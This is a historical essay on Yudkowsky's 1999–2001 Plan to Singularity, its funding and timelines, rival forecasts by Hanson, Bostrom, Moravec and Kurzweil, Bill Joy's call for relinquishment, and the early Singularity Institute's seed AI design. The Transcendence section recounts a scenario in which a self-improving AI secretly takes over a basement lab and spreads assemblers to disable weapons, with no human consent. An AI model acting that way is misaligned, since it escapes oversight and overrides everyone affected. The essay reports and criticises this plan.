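The compiler would also help hardware designers. Yudkowsky thought chip makers put one complicated processor on a chip because nobody knew how to program a thousand simple ones. An AI that could adapt existing programs to a thousand processors would remove this obstacle, and he called the resulting stage adaptive hardware utilization. He didn't count on it, because new hardware takes too long to develop.

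In Aicore Three, programmers would start to undo their earlier shortcuts. The AI would learn the links between existing modules, which people had previously made by hand, so that it could combine knowledge from all of them. Programmers would also document some or all of Aicore's code in a form the AI could use. Yudkowsky thought a Singularity was a real possibility at this stage, and he wanted almost all the precautions on the AI's goals that a true AI would need. However, he expected a superbly optimised program that could perform coding tricks but could not do science or discuss philosophy.

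In the next stage, ubiquitous AI, people could tell computers what they wanted in ordinary language, and all public software would merge into a "World Wide Program". Yudkowsky included this stage mostly in case someone wanted to talk to *Wired*. He thought it was unnecessary and feared it could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology.

In the next stage, Elisson, a research team would take the best version of Aicore and remove the remaining shortcuts. The team would explain every part of the program in a form it could use, from the code to the reasoning behind the design, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky wanted to start Elisson as soon as there was money for it, alongside the earlier stages, because a breakthrough might come at any time.

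### Transcendence

The final stage, Transcendence, would begin when Elisson showed flashes of creativity and seemed limited only by its hardware. If the Singularity Institute's own machines were too weak, it would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars, or wait until someone built a better one. Yudkowsky also wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, because an AI might attract attention if it tried to rent one. The laboratory would need little more than a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. He guessed that a superintelligence could use it to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days. Assemblers would then reproduce in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

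An earlier message gives an hour-by-hour version. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: The next 100 months*, hoped that nothing much would happen until July 2007. By then, people around the world would be donating their computers' spare capacity to a charity on the eighth of every month. The Institute would have started this custom, and Singularitarians would run it. The Institute would ask for the use of January's donation and announce that it was testing an AI, in technical language that avoided the word "Singularity". On 8 January 2008, Eastern time, the test would go like this:

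- *9 a.m.* The AI gets past its last obstacle and starts rewriting itself. The only sign is on a screen in one room at the Institute.
- *10 a.m.* It takes control of the basement laboratory and makes an assembler.
- *11 a.m.* Assemblers copy themselves throughout the atmosphere, with no visible effects.
- *2 p.m.* The Singularity happens everywhere on Earth.

By January 2000, Yudkowsky had given up on running the AI over the internet because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters and could have gone wrong in too many ways. But he still wanted secrecy. In the *Principles*, he predicted "a madhouse" if a Transcendence took place in public and lasted longer than milliseconds.

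Two days after the announcement, a reader, John Grigg, joked that taking control of things might upset the powers that be. Yudkowsky replied that he was working on a section called "The Last Minute" to address the issue more fully. The section does not appear in the April 2001 version.

### Paying for the work

Yudkowsky thought no single project could afford to write a mind, so he wanted other people to do most of the work for their own reasons. His model was the Web, whose core technologies were developed by small teams and whose content came from the rest of the world. He believed information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States and that large software projects were being slowed by their own complexity, so he expected companies to want an AI that made programming cheaper, even if it couldn't do a human expert's job. He called this "mundane AI", in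 contrast to the work of AI firms that had attracted investors by promising to replace experts and had failed.

As more companies used Aicore, more programmers would have a reason to improve it, and the improvements would attract more companies. Yudkowsky thought this growth required free, open-source code. He rejected venture capital because an investor would probably insist on private code. He thought the project would then have ten full-time developers, when it could have had one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers. Singularitarians could still make money by selling support and training.

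Giving the code away would let a company add private features to Flare and split its users. Yudkowsky planned to make the language so easy to extend that the Institute could add equivalent features at once. Patents were a more serious threat. A US patent lasts twenty years, so a patent on an algorithm essential to thinking would outlast his deadline. He proposed a "patentleft" licence that would require anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use any resulting invention. If this failed in court, anonymous programmers overseas could write the infringing modules, and users' computers could download them.

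He called his development times "wild guesses". He expected Flare Zero to become public six months to a year after he handed it to another programmer, and to be stable enough for AI work after one to two years. He would need another six to twelve months to design Aicore One. After two or three years it would do something impressive enough to attract volunteers, and a year later it would be ready for businesses. On this schedule, it would take four years to reach a substantial number of users, which left six years for the remaining stages. He saw no point in scheduling those six years in detail.

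The Institute would grow whenever money arrived, and he sketched four sizes for it:

| Funding | What the Institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain legal status as a charity, apply for grants and accept donations |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Employ one developer on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, hold conventions and perhaps begin Elisson |
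| $100 million to $1 billion | Complete Elisson, fund research in cognitive science and campaign on a large scale |

He was confident of reaching the Singularity only with the largest budget. The $300,000 he wanted for the first three years was 0.3% of that budget's low end and would have supported two programmers. However, he thought a couple of dozen people could probably finish the work given unlimited time, so most of the extra money was for speed. He warned that his figures might not even be the right order of magnitude, because he had found little information on what charities cost to run. For comparison, he used the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997.

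Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. He suggested designing space stations in which some people could survive a nanowar. But he thought the most effective measure would be to design a "brute force" seed AI in advance and run it as soon as molecular computers existed. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by examining far more moves, and Yudkowsky speculated that a badly designed AI could make up for its stupidity in the same way. In case of a nuclear war, he proposed preserving AI research in Australia for the survivors.

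### Publicity and opposition

The early publicity was meant to find founders, donors, writers and exceptional programmers. Yudkowsky estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful Singularitarian, or perhaps a tenth as many if they already liked science fiction and futuristic technology. He picked out the technology site Slashdot and the magazines *Mondo 2000*, *Analog* and *F&SF* as outlets. Later in the plan, the Institute would try to win over all of Silicon Valley. He wanted to address the general public only if the Singularity was going to become a public issue anyway.

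Introductory articles would leave out the most alarming ideas and refer readers to websites with fuller accounts. Yudkowsky considered an introduction honest if someone who went on to read everything would not feel it had been a lie. A writer who expected an AI to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule should not describe a modest group of enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, but could leave the form of the help vague. Yudkowsky thought the two scenarios had the same moral structure and differed only in scale. Many readers would have disagreed, and the difference in scale could easily have determined whether they supported or opposed the project.

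He expected opposition from people with religious or moral objections and from people who had learned about AI from *Star Trek*. To protect the project from hostile laws, he wanted it to keep copies of its files in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI research completely, contributors could hide their identities with encryption and continue underground. He hoped legislators might decide against a ban if they knew the work would move abroad.

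### Who decides when to switch it on

Yudkowsky feared that when the seed AI was ready, the Institute's board would be too afraid to go ahead. Its members might be donors who had found the idea of the Singularity exciting but never really expected it to happen. They might cancel the project, or insist on adding rules of behaviour like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered unworkable.

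When asked who should decide how to program the last AI, Yudkowsky first answered, "Well, me, of course." More generally, he thought the decision should go to whoever understood the AI best, as with any other feature of the design. He argued that the deep policy questions about the Singularity were engineering questions. If Singularitarians could settle the AI's goals by vote, he saw no reason to exclude the board, the government or every television commentator. He accepted that the engineers might make mistakes, but thought that making the decision political would be worse.

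The Institute would keep its engineers independent by giving them the right to resign together and take the code elsewhere. It would publish its accounts and, if Yudkowsky got his way, its salaries, so that a new organisation could easily copy it. The board could still use pay to influence staff, but it would lose them if it interfered too much.

The argument combines two questions that need different kinds of expertise. Engineers are the best judges of whether a goal system will work as they intend, but that doesn't qualify them to choose the goals, or to decide for everyone else that the AI should run at all. Yudkowsky reassured readers that a person who really understood the AI would be unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal, but such a person could still make choices that other people would hate. Engineers were protected from the board by their right to leave, but the plan gave the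 public no protection from the engineers. Anybody with the open-source code and a big enough computer could also change the goals and run a different AI.

In September 2000 a list member named Emlyn made a similar complaint about plans to build a guardian AI, saying he had not noticed any step in them for obtaining broad consensus before "flicking the switch". Samantha Atkins replied that everyone on the list did "know better". That reply was about intelligence and did not address Emlyn's question about permission.

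### The weakest steps

Some of the fourteen stages were optional. Yudkowsky did not rely on adaptive hardware or ubiquitous AI, and he could write Aicore One without Flare. The essential stages were Aicore One, Aicore Two, then the self-optimizing compiler, then Aicore Three and finally Elisson. Flare became essential at the compiler stage because he thought the compiler required an annotative language.

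The plan therefore depended on Aicore One, which needed enough general reasoning for a developer to describe a subject and leave the thinking to the AI. Providing that reasoning was already a large part of the problem of building an AI, and the plan required it near the beginning, before the industry that was meant to make such problems easier. The best precedent was Eurisko, which had needed Lenat's daily supervision. Yudkowsky conceded that Aicore One was "simply an idea", and that a team could not build it from the description without a specialist's help. He had no publishable account of Flare either, and apologised for promoting "vaporware", software that exists only in announcements.

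The modules might also have been hard to combine. Yudkowsky suspected that in the first version two modules would work together only if the designer of one knew about the other. A library of 100 modules contains 4,950 pairs, so the work of connecting them could have grown much faster than the library. He hoped that shared modules, such as the one for causes, would let other modules work together. Otherwise, the industry would have had to succeed without these connections before Aicore Three, when the AI was supposed to learn them.

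With optimisation alone, the self-optimizing compiler would soon stop improving. Suppose it rewrites its own code to do the same work twice as fast. If it runs again, it will make the same choices in half the time and produce the same program. To improve further, it has to invent better methods. Yudkowsky recognised this limit and wrote that self-modification was necessary, but that a Singularity would also require a "fundamental spark of creativity".

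The Plan to Singularity doesn't explain how to give an AI the ability to invent. Yudkowsky argued that a search through every possible design would in theory find any invention, so a self-modifying mind that understands such searches should be able to invent in practice. This doesn't follow, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs just 1,000 bits long, and no computer could try them all. An inventor has to know which few are worth trying, and Elisson's builders had to supply that ability.

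He expected the AI to pass through human-level intelligence quickly, because each improvement would help it make the next. As evidence, he said that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. But modern humans had accumulated knowledge for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a program, and Neanderthals were extinct by then. If the AI stopped at about the human level, he wrote, the Institute would reluctantly have to announce it and hope for the best.

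The schedule was also very tight. Flare Two had to wait at least a year after Flare One, and the compiler had to wait until Flare and Aicore had been in use for a few years. Aicore Three and Elisson came later, and the plan fit all of this into the six years after the first AI found customers. Yudkowsky admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was a little unrealistic.

By April 2001 Yudkowsky had dropped much of the plan. In a note at the head of version 1.0.10, he explained that because seed AI was now better understood, it might be possible to build one with fewer resources, and perhaps without an AI industry. A private team at the Singularity Institute would now develop the seed AI in three stages, without open-source code. He kept the original plan in case the problem turned out to be harder than he expected.

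## Which technology would come first: forecasts of 1994 to 2000

The advocates expected nanotechnology, AI, uploading and enhanced brains to arrive within about sixty years. They cared less about the dates than about the order, because the first technology to arrive could speed up the others or prevent them. A superintelligent AI might design assemblers within days, but a war fought with assemblers could kill everyone who might have built the AI. The same plan would still make sense if every forecast was twenty years too early, but it might not if the wrong technology came first.

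### Yudkowsky's estimates

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave his dates in "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies arrived first.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | About 2010 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
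| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started his nanotechnology estimate from a 1995 article in *Wired* that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He adjusted this for other experts' guesses and for later progress, which gave him a 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 and even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He called his dates for the other technologies best guesses and mostly did not explain them.

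Yudkowsky wanted to know how far away each technology was on its own, so that he could see which ones might overtake nanotechnology. The dates in the table therefore don't form a single timeline. The date for uploading assumes no nanotechnology, and the date for AI assumes no molecular computers to run it on. If assemblers arrived in 2010, uploading might follow long before 2040, and AI might come well before 2020.

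### The race with nanotechnology

He thought AI, though ten years behind nanotechnology, had a chance of coming first because it was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to accelerate, so he considered it basically impossible for uploading to come first. Counting from 2000, AI researchers would have to do twenty years' work in ten to catch up with nanotechnology, and uploading researchers would have to do forty years' work in the same time.

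However, the dates alone do not favour AI, since headbands had the same date and re-engineered adults were due five years earlier. Yudkowsky's choice also depended on how much faster each technology would develop with more money and people, but he gave no figures for this. His judgment was plausible, because one programmer with a computer can start writing an AI, while rebuilding human brains requires surgeons, volunteers and legal permission.

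Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended on the danger of nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as they could, keep the technology from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack. He also expected individuals inside and outside those organisations to try to seize control. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lacked them. For example, a country needs large factories and years of work to build a nuclear arsenal, but self-copying assemblers might produce a decisive arsenal before a rival noticed.

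Yudkowsky admitted he found it hard to picture the descent into war. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what people could do with it at each stage, or how long the software would take. These details mattered because if useful weapons came twenty years after the first assembler, the deadline for AI would be 2030, and by his own estimates AI would come first without any special effort.

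The people around the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, also tended to expect nanotechnology first, but they thought humanity could survive it. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had proposed that cautious democracies develop assemblers first and use them to build "active shields", defensive machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as an immune system does. If this worked, humanity would not need AI before nanotechnology arrived. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had built an assembler, let alone a weapon or shield made with one.

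### The decision example

Yudkowsky gave a small example of how to choose between actions when several futures are possible:

- Action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with a probability of 50%.
- Action 2 leads to nanowar with a probability of 20% and to a Singularity with a probability of 45%.

The value of each action is the sum of the values of its possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If *S* is how good a Singularity is, *W* is how bad a nanowar is, and a future with neither counts as zero, then action 1 is worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*W* and action 2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*W*. The difference in favor of action 2 is 0.10*W* − 0.05*S*, so action 2 is better only if a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. If *S* and *W* are both 100, action 1 is worth 20 and action 2 is worth 25. If *S* is 100 but *W* is only 40, action 1 is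 worth 38 and action 2 is worth 37.

Yudkowsky did not assign values to the two outcomes, and he said he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. He thought it was enough to estimate the relative sizes to within a factor of ten, and that the method was the wrong one if small changes in the assumptions changed the answer.

He also did not think a future with neither outcome could last. He believed life as we know it ends either when people blow themselves up or when they invent better minds, so "neither" only means "not yet". Action 2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and raises the chance of "not yet" by fifteen, from 20% to 35%, so it is the better choice if more than a third of the "not yet" cases eventually end in a Singularity.

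Yudkowsky's warning against fighting between the AI and nanotechnology camps also applied to people who preferred uploading to AI. If they tried to sabotage AI research, he thought, the fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He concluded that nobody was in a position to be picky about which kind of Singularity they got.

The example leaves out the possibility that the AI itself kills everyone. If nanowar is very likely and a hostile AI very unlikely, this omission makes little difference. But someone who thought a hurried AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology could use the same method to conclude that people should slow AI down. Without the nanowar premise, there was no 2010 deadline and much less reason to accept whatever kind of superintelligence came first.

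### If nanotechnology won

By 2000, Yudkowsky feared that the deadline might be closer to 2005, which he called "damned tenuous", so he planned for losing the race. His first priority was survival stations in space, because he reasoned that if any intelligent life survived in the solar system, someone would eventually build an AI. The stations had to exist before military nanotechnology did, be out of the line of fire, support life indefinitely, and let their population grow to a reasonable size. The Institute could start by paying for a paper on what such a station would need.

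He had more hope for the brute-force seed AI, which the Institute would run on molecular computers. Since these computers would probably be among the first products of nanotechnology, the dangerous period between nanotechnology and the Singularity might be short. But nobody could test the program before the hardware existed, so its builders would have to run an AI they had never seen working, during an arms race.

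If that failed, the next option was to enhance a human brain by any means available, probably by attaching tiny devices to individual neurons. The enhanced person might then be able to write the brute-force AI or otherwise deal with the crisis. Yudkowsky saw that the timing was bad, because machines that work safely inside a body are much harder to build than weapons for use in the open air. The researchers would need to do much of the design beforehand, cut corners on safety, or trust whoever controlled the technology.

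He also suggested training people to be more rational by letting them watch their own brain activity on a scanner. If they learned to notice when they were rationalising and stop, they might be hard to corrupt, and a government with nanotechnology might hand its power over to them. He gave this only a "fringe probability". More modestly, he proposed making sure that Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, knew who the Singularitarians were before it succeeded.

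### Uploads before AI

Hanson had argued for a different order six years before the plan. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered what would happen if AI turned out to be one of the hardest design problems people ever faced. He gave no dates, but expected three steps:

1. Computers become as powerful as the human brain, while programmers still don't know how to write software with human intelligence.
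2. Scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, and to record how all the parts of one brain are connected. They can then run a copy of that brain.
3. Much later, people learn enough to design a human-level AI or to substantially modify the uploads.

He compared the second step to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can translate the code line by line without knowing what the program is for.

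Most of the article is about economics. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for its brain and body and still find life worth living. She and other uploads might keep agreeing to such offers until the wages of contract lawyers fell to about the lowest that any capable upload would accept. Since copies need no childhood or schooling, the upload population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware and the economy could absorb the workers.

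Ordinary people who depended on wages would lose their income. But total wealth would grow, so people who owned shares or property could become richer without working. Hanson advised readers to diversify their investments, and politicians, if they had to act, to tax uploads rather than ban them.

He also argued that it would be harmful for politicians to delay uploading. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run fast and copy themselves cheaply from the start. The change would be more sudden, and the first few uploads would have a greater advantage over everyone else. He thought delaying nanotechnology would have the opposite effect, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up. But the delay could make the change more sudden if people designed nanotechnological devices in advance, as Yudkowsky's survival stations required.

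Hanson's order depends on AI being harder than copying a brain. His evidence was his impression from nine years of AI research, and he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed. A shortcut between his first and second steps is also possible. Scientists who could model parts of the brain well might work out how the brain learns, and use the same principles in an AI before anyone copied a whole person.

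### Forecasts from computer power

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, expected researchers to take this shortcut. He thought they would need to know only the brain's learning rules and its rough initial structure. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which scientists redirected visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. These results suggest that much of the cortex is a general learning device that adapts to whatever signals it gets. Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about it by 2012.

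He estimated the hardware needed by multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the signals per second. This gave an upper limit of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the same as the similar calculation in the Extropians' FAQ. He took his lower figure, 10¹⁴, from Moravec. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines they could use.

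Moravec got his figure from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained the calculation:

- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would take a billion instructions per second to match the retina.
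- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

He did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" available. He thought the important date was when enough computing power to do so would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

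Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he had put the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the hardware in about ten years. He raised the estimate to 10¹³ by the mid-1980s and to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase did not change his date for an affordable machine, about 2020 to 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

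Ray Kurzweil used a larger estimate of the brain's computing speed and a faster trend in computer speed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match the result by about 2020. Under his "law of accelerating returns", unlike Moore's Law, the rate of doubling itself increases. According to Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the article. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of Kurzweil's later books, lowers the brain estimate slightly and moves the date to about 2023.

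| Forecast | Operations per second for a brain | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | 10¹⁵ | No date |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for about $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2024, in the best supercomputers |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020, for $1,000 |

The estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but this changes the dates by only ten years if hardware doubles in power every year, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina might be unlike the rest of the brain. His own estimate was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, which would delay the hardware by less than seven years at the same rate.

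A more serious problem is whether hardware held AI back. Moravec thought it did, because AI researchers had used computers of about the same speed for thirty years. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, which a faster computer would not supply. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on computers for the rest.

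Moravec responded to the challenge with a simple model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers were fast enough. Ten researchers given supercomputers for the same money would have fast enough hardware in year 14. But he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, so the model rather supports Hanson's point that computing power is only part of the problem. Hanson answered that the model needed to include the number and cost of the trials required. Otherwise, the best policy might be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap. Dan Clemmensen, who had given Yudkowsky the idea for the self-optimizing compiler, suggested that specialised chips could already provide enough power, in which case human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming.

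It is also hard to tell from hardware forecasts whether AI or uploading will come first, since both need a computer as powerful as a brain. The forecasters had to judge which software was harder to develop, and they disagreed. In his 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec wrote that directly imitating nervous systems was very slow. He preferred to develop robots in stages, as evolution had developed animals, and hoped that a large robot industry would pay for the work. Bostrom wanted to use the brain's principles, Hanson expected people to copy the brain itself, and Yudkowsky planned to write a mind largely by hand.

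Bostrom was the least committed to a particular order. During the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, he called it an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first, and thought that either would fairly soon lead to the other. He later became more cautious about dates. In 2005 he noted that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought less than 50% likely.

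### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

All these forecasters assumed that the technologies would arrive in some order. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked whether people should develop them at all. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky published his plan.

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but he thought a small group might eventually need only knowledge to make a plague or a destructive nanomachine. Such products could also copy themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread everywhere. He accepted much of what Moravec and Kurzweil predicted about hardware, and expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the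 personal computers of 2000.

His answer was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He took hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons and from international treaties against biological and chemical ones. He admitted that verification would be difficult, and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He rejected Drexler's shields because a defence powerful enough to stop replicators might malfunction and attack the living world.

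Kurzweil replied that these technologies come from thousands of small and mostly useful advances, so a government could stop them only with totalitarian control, and the work would continue underground. He favoured giving up narrow categories of especially dangerous work, such as building replicators that could survive in the natural environment, which the Foresight Institute's guidelines ruled out. Max More argued that relinquishment was unworkable, and also unethical because it would deny people technologies that could prevent suffering and death. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that public opposition had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food.

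Yudkowsky had already argued that a ban would leave nanotechnology to terrorists and rogue states. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he marked relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

The history of biological weapons partly supports both sides. Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Joy's critics were right that a treaty could fail in this way, but their objections apply mostly to a permanent worldwide ban. A partial or temporary ban might still have gained time, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 to build a seed AI.

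## The Singularity Institute and its seed AI design, 2000 to 2003

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, Georgia, almost seven months after publishing the plan. His co-founders were Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. The institute's "About" page, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes, dates the incorporation to 27 July 2000. The first tax return also gives July, so accounts that put the founding in June are wrong. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, gives 22 July, but the institute's own date is better evidence.

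On its tax return, the institute described its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Individual donors provided all of its money. The plan had called for paying a developer to work on Flare, but the institute paid only the salary of Yudkowsky, its research fellow. It did not hire a second full-time employee until March 2004, when Tyler Emerson became executive director. In May 2004 the institute was still looking for donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky, according to its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004).

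### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky gave up the idea of an open-source AI industry within months. On 18 May 2000, he told the Extropians' mailing list about a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It was unfinished, but he announced, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

By 1 September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. Timelines quotes him as saying this was because the institute now existed and the new paper had changed his strategy. He now wanted a private team to build the seed AI in three stages. He made this large change based on a theory, without a working program to show that the job was smaller than he had thought.

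In January 2001 a reader named Jim Fehlinger pointed out that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change:

- He had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power.
- He had reduced his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude.
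- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had advanced somewhat faster.
- He had started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

The last reason is about how to plan and gives no evidence that the Singularity would come sooner. The second reason is more interesting. Yudkowsky thought the brain needed so many neurons mainly because they were slow, and that it used them to do in one step what a fast processor could do in sequence. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, so a thought that takes half a second has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. A one-gigahertz processor can take five million steps in the time a neuron takes one. He compared the brain's situation to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz computer, which would need a huge number of processors. His argument is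 plausible for arithmetic and logic but much less so for vision, because the eye delivers about a million signals at once and a computer has to process all of them.

Yudkowsky still allowed for dates up to 2020, but told Fehlinger that 2025 now seemed absurdly late. The *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions, records a fuller forecast from 2001 that the institute's seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The entry relies on a much later forum post, so the January message is better evidence. It supports the 2008 date and the 2020 limit but does not mention 2005.

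### A mind in five levels

Yudkowsky developed the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, then in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which the institute released in May 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it in the most detail. He wrote it as a chapter for a book edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin.

He argued that intelligence requires many specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body, where losing one, such as the heart, can be fatal. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way one equation can explain many physical events. He thought researchers tested one principle at a time and then discarded it, so they had treated Eurisko as a failed theory when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics as a tool. He also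 did not think neural networks were generally intelligent just because researchers could train them on many different problems.

His design has five levels, each built from the one below:

- *Code* is the program itself, with its functions and data structures. The equivalent in a person is the brain's neurons and their wiring.
- *Sensory modalities* organise raw data into perceptions. Human vision finds edges, surfaces and objects in a pattern of light. It also gives people a place to imagine things, so they can picture an object that isn't there.
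- *Concepts* are reusable patterns that a mind takes from its experiences. Someone who has learned the concept "red" can recognise a new red object, and can also imagine red grass.
- *Thoughts* combine concepts for a single occasion, as a sentence combines words.
- *Deliberation* is a series of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Many earlier AI programs represented knowledge as a semantic network, in which a symbol for "red" might link to a symbol for "colour". Such a program can report that red is a colour, but it cannot see or imagine red. Yudkowsky considered semantic networks "poisonous" to AI research. He thought the early researchers had left out the senses without finding out what the senses contribute to thinking, and so had not replaced them. He admitted that the failure of AI without senses was by itself weak evidence that AI needed them, because AI that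 could not walk on two legs had failed too.

A mind also needs to connect its ideas to the world, and Yudkowsky set out four increasingly difficult tests of whether it does. The mind's model of a thing should match what the mind perceives, predict what it will perceive next, and let it choose between possible actions by their expected results. In the fourth test, the mind starts with a result it wants and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

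According to Yudkowsky, an AI project could build all this in a different order from evolution. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so our ancestors acquired much complicated but specialised brain machinery before general intelligence appeared. A human designer can plan the whole system first and start with a crude version of every part, which would produce a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could then help with its own construction.

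### A sense for source code

The "codic cortex" of the 2000 plan became, in the later design, a sensory modality that would let the AI perceive programs as directly as people perceive objects.

A person reads a program as text and has to work out what it does. Codic perception would do some of this work automatically. For example, the AI might see at once that two routines do the same job or that a value never changes, just as a person sees that two chairs are the same colour. It could then form programming concepts from many such perceptions and use them to think about its own code.

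Suppose the AI has a routine that looks for duplicates among 10,000 memories by comparing each one with all the others. This takes about 50 million comparisons. Under Yudkowsky's design, the AI might improve the routine like this:

1. The codic modality detects two loops, one inside the other, that both run through the same list.
2. The AI predicts that twice as many memories would mean four times as much work.
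3. It sets a goal of finding the same duplicates with fewer comparisons. Working backwards, it realises that it could skip most comparisons if identical memories were next to each other.
4. It already has the concept "sorted" from other lists, where sorting put identical items together. It combines this with its picture of the routine to form the thought "sort the memories first".
5. It estimates that sorting would take about 130,000 comparisons and checking neighbours another 10,000. It makes sure nothing else depends on the original order, tests both versions on the same memories, and replaces the old one.

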